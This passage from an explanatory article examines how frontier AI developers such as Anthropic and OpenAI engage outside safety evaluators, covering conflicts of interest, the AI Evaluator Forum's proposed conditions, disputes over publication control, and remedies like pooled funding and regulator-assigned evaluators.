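Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a closer commercial tie to the developer. Anthropic named Accenture in September 2026, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will fund the work directly. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. A damaging report from Faculty could hurt a business that its parent company is trying to build.

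Accenture may be able to supply far more people than a small non-profit, and the partnership doesn't prove that Faculty will soften its findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. But if Faculty published a mild report, readers would struggle to tell whether the company had been careful or Faculty had been lenient with a business partner.

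Public bodies don't need developers' fees, but they can introduce conflicts of interest by delegating the work. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that in February 2025 the institute made Scale AI the first outside company authorised to test models on its behalf. Scale AI's main business was supplying AI training data, so the developers it tested could also be its customers. Testing was voluntary, and developers could decide whether to share their results with the government.

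Public institutes can also help without testing anything themselves. Britain's AISI reported in July 2026 that an international network of such institutes had completed its first guidance on good practice, meant to support third-party evaluators. Common methods would make it easier for one evaluator to repeat another's work.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter on what developers should accept when they bring evaluators inside. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October, according to Reuters, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

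1. Developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control.
2. Each developer should use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers should be able to redact only for a limited set of reasons and within a time limit, and should let evaluators speak directly to the board.
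4. Evaluators should have protection against lawsuits and loss of funding if they reach unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Accenture's joint business with Anthropic looks like a clear breach of the condition on other commercial ties. The protection against retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. CNBC reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed say they believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

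Evaluators would benefit from these conditions through better access and more secure funding. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, also works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This doesn't make the conditions unreasonable, since American law already restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to companies they audit, for much the same reason.

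The forum's longer standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The forum lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and work by Transluce and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio as early examples of its use. Bak-Coleman finds several gaps in the standard's rules on conflicts of interest. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose if a competitor of the developer owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

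He illustrates the problem with an invented founder who leaves an AI company and gives his shares to his sister, who stays there. The founder then starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity, and the father has been asked to invest in the company. While the founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

The forum could fix most of these problems by requiring evaluators to disclose recent jobs, current offers and their donors' shareholdings. Outright bans would shrink an already small pool of evaluators, because some of the few people who can evaluate frontier models learned how at a developer. Disclosure can't solve another problem Bak-Coleman raises, which is that evaluators want developers to invite them back. But his description of these evaluations as "clearly captured" goes too far. METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's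 August risk report understated how much the company's research had accelerated, which a captured evaluator would probably have left out.

### Why developers want control

A developer that opens its systems to outsiders takes risks. Evaluators may learn how it trains its models, which would be useful to rivals. A leak could also matter financially to Anthropic and OpenAI, which may both soon sell shares to the public at very high valuations. Documents about safeguards could help attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that repeating a developer's tests can reveal methods it wants to keep secret.

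Reuters reports that developers have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, to stop evaluators' staff from taking secrets to a rival. An observer would protect secrets but might also stop an engineer from admitting that a monitor doesn't work. A ban on working at two developers would cause little disruption if it applied to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and one of them would lose an experienced assessor.

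Confidentiality agreements can deal with secrets that have nothing to do with safety, such as a customer's name. The harder cases involve facts that are both commercially valuable and necessary for judging risk, such as the causes of the speed-up in Anthropic's research, which METR studied. No general rule will settle every such case, so it matters a great deal who makes the final decision.

### The negotiations over publication

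In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two people with knowledge of the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

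Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it wasn't accurate for all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

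These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters reported. If a company alone decides what is confidential, it can remove the evidence for an evaluator's conclusions without changing the conclusions.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 show how broadly confidential information can be defined. Under one of them, assessors had to get written approval before publishing research. Confidential information included outputs from unreleased models, the assessor's own work on those models and the terms of the agreement. This might only delay publication if the model came out a month later, but if OpenAI used the model internally and never released it, the assessor might never be free to publish the results without permission. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

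OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking facts is sensible because outsiders make mistakes, but a company can point out an error without the power to block the report. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research is better, since it doesn't let OpenAI request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Anthropic published a clearer system on 15 October, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It has three tiers:

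| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

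Anthropic can reasonably check whether a new partner keeps secrets before sharing more of them. But an evaluator that hopes for more access has a strong reason to please Anthropic with its first report, which Anthropic can block for any reason. Anthropic could protect itself just as well if it could block only the confidential material in a report.

### Remedies for dependence

Several reforms could make evaluators less dependent on developers, though each deals with a different weakness.

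| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of redactions | Readers can't tell whether evidence is missing | The evidence stays secret, as does anything the evaluator never saw |
| Full report to a board or government | No outsider with authority sees the redacted evidence | The public still has to trust someone, and the recipient may do nothing |
| Pooled funding | An evaluator may lose income after a bad report | The developer still controls access |
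| Assignment by a regulator | A developer can pick a lenient evaluator or drop a tough one | There are few evaluators to assign |
| Repeat checks | The evaluator's work may be careless or slanted | Some judgements have no clear right answer |

Disclosing redactions is the easiest remedy. In October METR proposed that developers commit to it, along with private staff interviews and timely publication. An evaluator can state how much the developer removed, why, and whether the conclusions depend on the removed material. If the evaluator can also say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, the developer has to weigh the embarrassment against the value of the secret. The evaluator should also list refused requests for access, since a report may have no redactions only because the developer never showed the evaluator anything sensitive.

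A full report to a board would let people with power over the company read the missing evidence. Transluce's complete findings on OpenAI will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Directors can act quickly, but they may have helped approve the practices being criticized. A government office would be more independent and could compare developers, which METR avoided doing in public. It would need secure storage, staff who understand the evidence, and a willingness to act on it.

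Pooled funding would work much like the central fund in Gujarat. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each paid $5 million a year, the fund would have $30 million annually, enough for several of the most demanding audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or about $200 million a year, so the cost is not prohibitive. The companies would have to commit the money in advance, because a developer that could stop paying after a bad report would still have leverage. They also shouldn't control who receives the money.

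If a regulator assigned evaluators, the developer could no longer decide whether to invite them back, so this would most directly address their fear of losing access. The regulator could appoint an evaluator from a qualified list for three years, which would give the evaluator time to learn the developer's systems. The choice of Scale AI shows that the regulator would also need rules against other business ties. Illinois's law requires an independent audit but leaves the developer to hire the auditor.

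Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depended on one another. If a central fund pays but the client still chooses, auditors can compete to be lenient. If a regulator assigns auditors but the fee is too low, the auditors will skip measurements. If nobody repeats any of the work, a client can secretly pay the auditor. An AI regulator that adopted only assignment would face the same problems and would also need the power to make developers open their systems to an evaluator they hadn't chosen.
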